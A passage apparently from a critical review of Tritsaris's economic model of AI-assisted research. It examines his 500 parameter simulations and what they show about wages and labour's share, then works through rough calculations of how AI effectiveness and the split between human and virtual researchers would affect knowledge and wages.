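Tritsaris also ran 500 simulations of a model, varying 13 parameters within ranges around their baseline values. These parameters include the exponents for human and AI research, the cost of validating ideas and the share of all labour in research. Tritsaris kept only the simulations that converged, then used a random forest to find which parameters best predicted wages and labour's share of output.

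Labour's share depended mainly on capital per worker. Wages responded to many parameters, especially those governing the growth of knowledge. Tritsaris concludes that policy could influence wages and labour's share largely independently. A 10% increase or decrease in both capital per worker and the parameter for how steeply validation costs rise shifted wages and labour's share by about 4%.

These simulations provide little evidence about growth. A simulation counted as converged when wages and labour's share had almost stopped changing, so the selection excludes any economy in which wages keep rising. It would also exclude explosive growth, if any parameter combination produced it.

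The 13 parameters do not include the level of AI effectiveness or the split between human and virtual researchers. The split could not be a parameter because Tritsaris had already dropped the fixed total of posts. The parameter for the share of labour in research, which ranges from 1% to 3%, covers only how people are divided between research and production.

Two of the parameters concern AI. One is ξ, the percentage rise in the flow of ideas from a 1% rise in AI effectiveness, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The other is how strongly automation in the economy improves AI. If AI's effectiveness without automation is 1, ξ matters only through the improvement from automation, because 1^ξ is 1 for every ξ. Varying ξ is therefore not a substitute for varying effectiveness. With half of all tasks automated and the feedback from automation to AI at its baseline strength, AI multiplies the flow of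 ideas by 1.15 at the lowest ξ and by 1.5 at the highest.

The equations allow a rough version of the missing test. If automation stays the same, the eventual level of knowledge is proportional to ψ^(ξ/(θ−1+β)), where ψ is AI effectiveness and θ determines how steeply validation costs rise. At the baseline values of ξ = 0.4, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI effectiveness raises knowledge 1.85-fold. Wages are proportional to knowledge to the power of 0.3, so they rise by about 20%. With ξ at 0.6 and θ at 1, both within the ranges Tritsaris uses, the same tenfold increase would raise wages 2.3-fold.

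Testing the split between human and virtual researchers requires restoring the fixed total of posts to the model and holding AI effectiveness constant. If a laboratory with 100 posts moves from 10 virtual researchers to 50, the flow of ideas rises by about 50% at the baseline exponents. If every laboratory did the same, knowledge would eventually be about 31% higher and wages about 9% higher. A further increase from 50 virtual researchers to 90 would reverse the whole gain.
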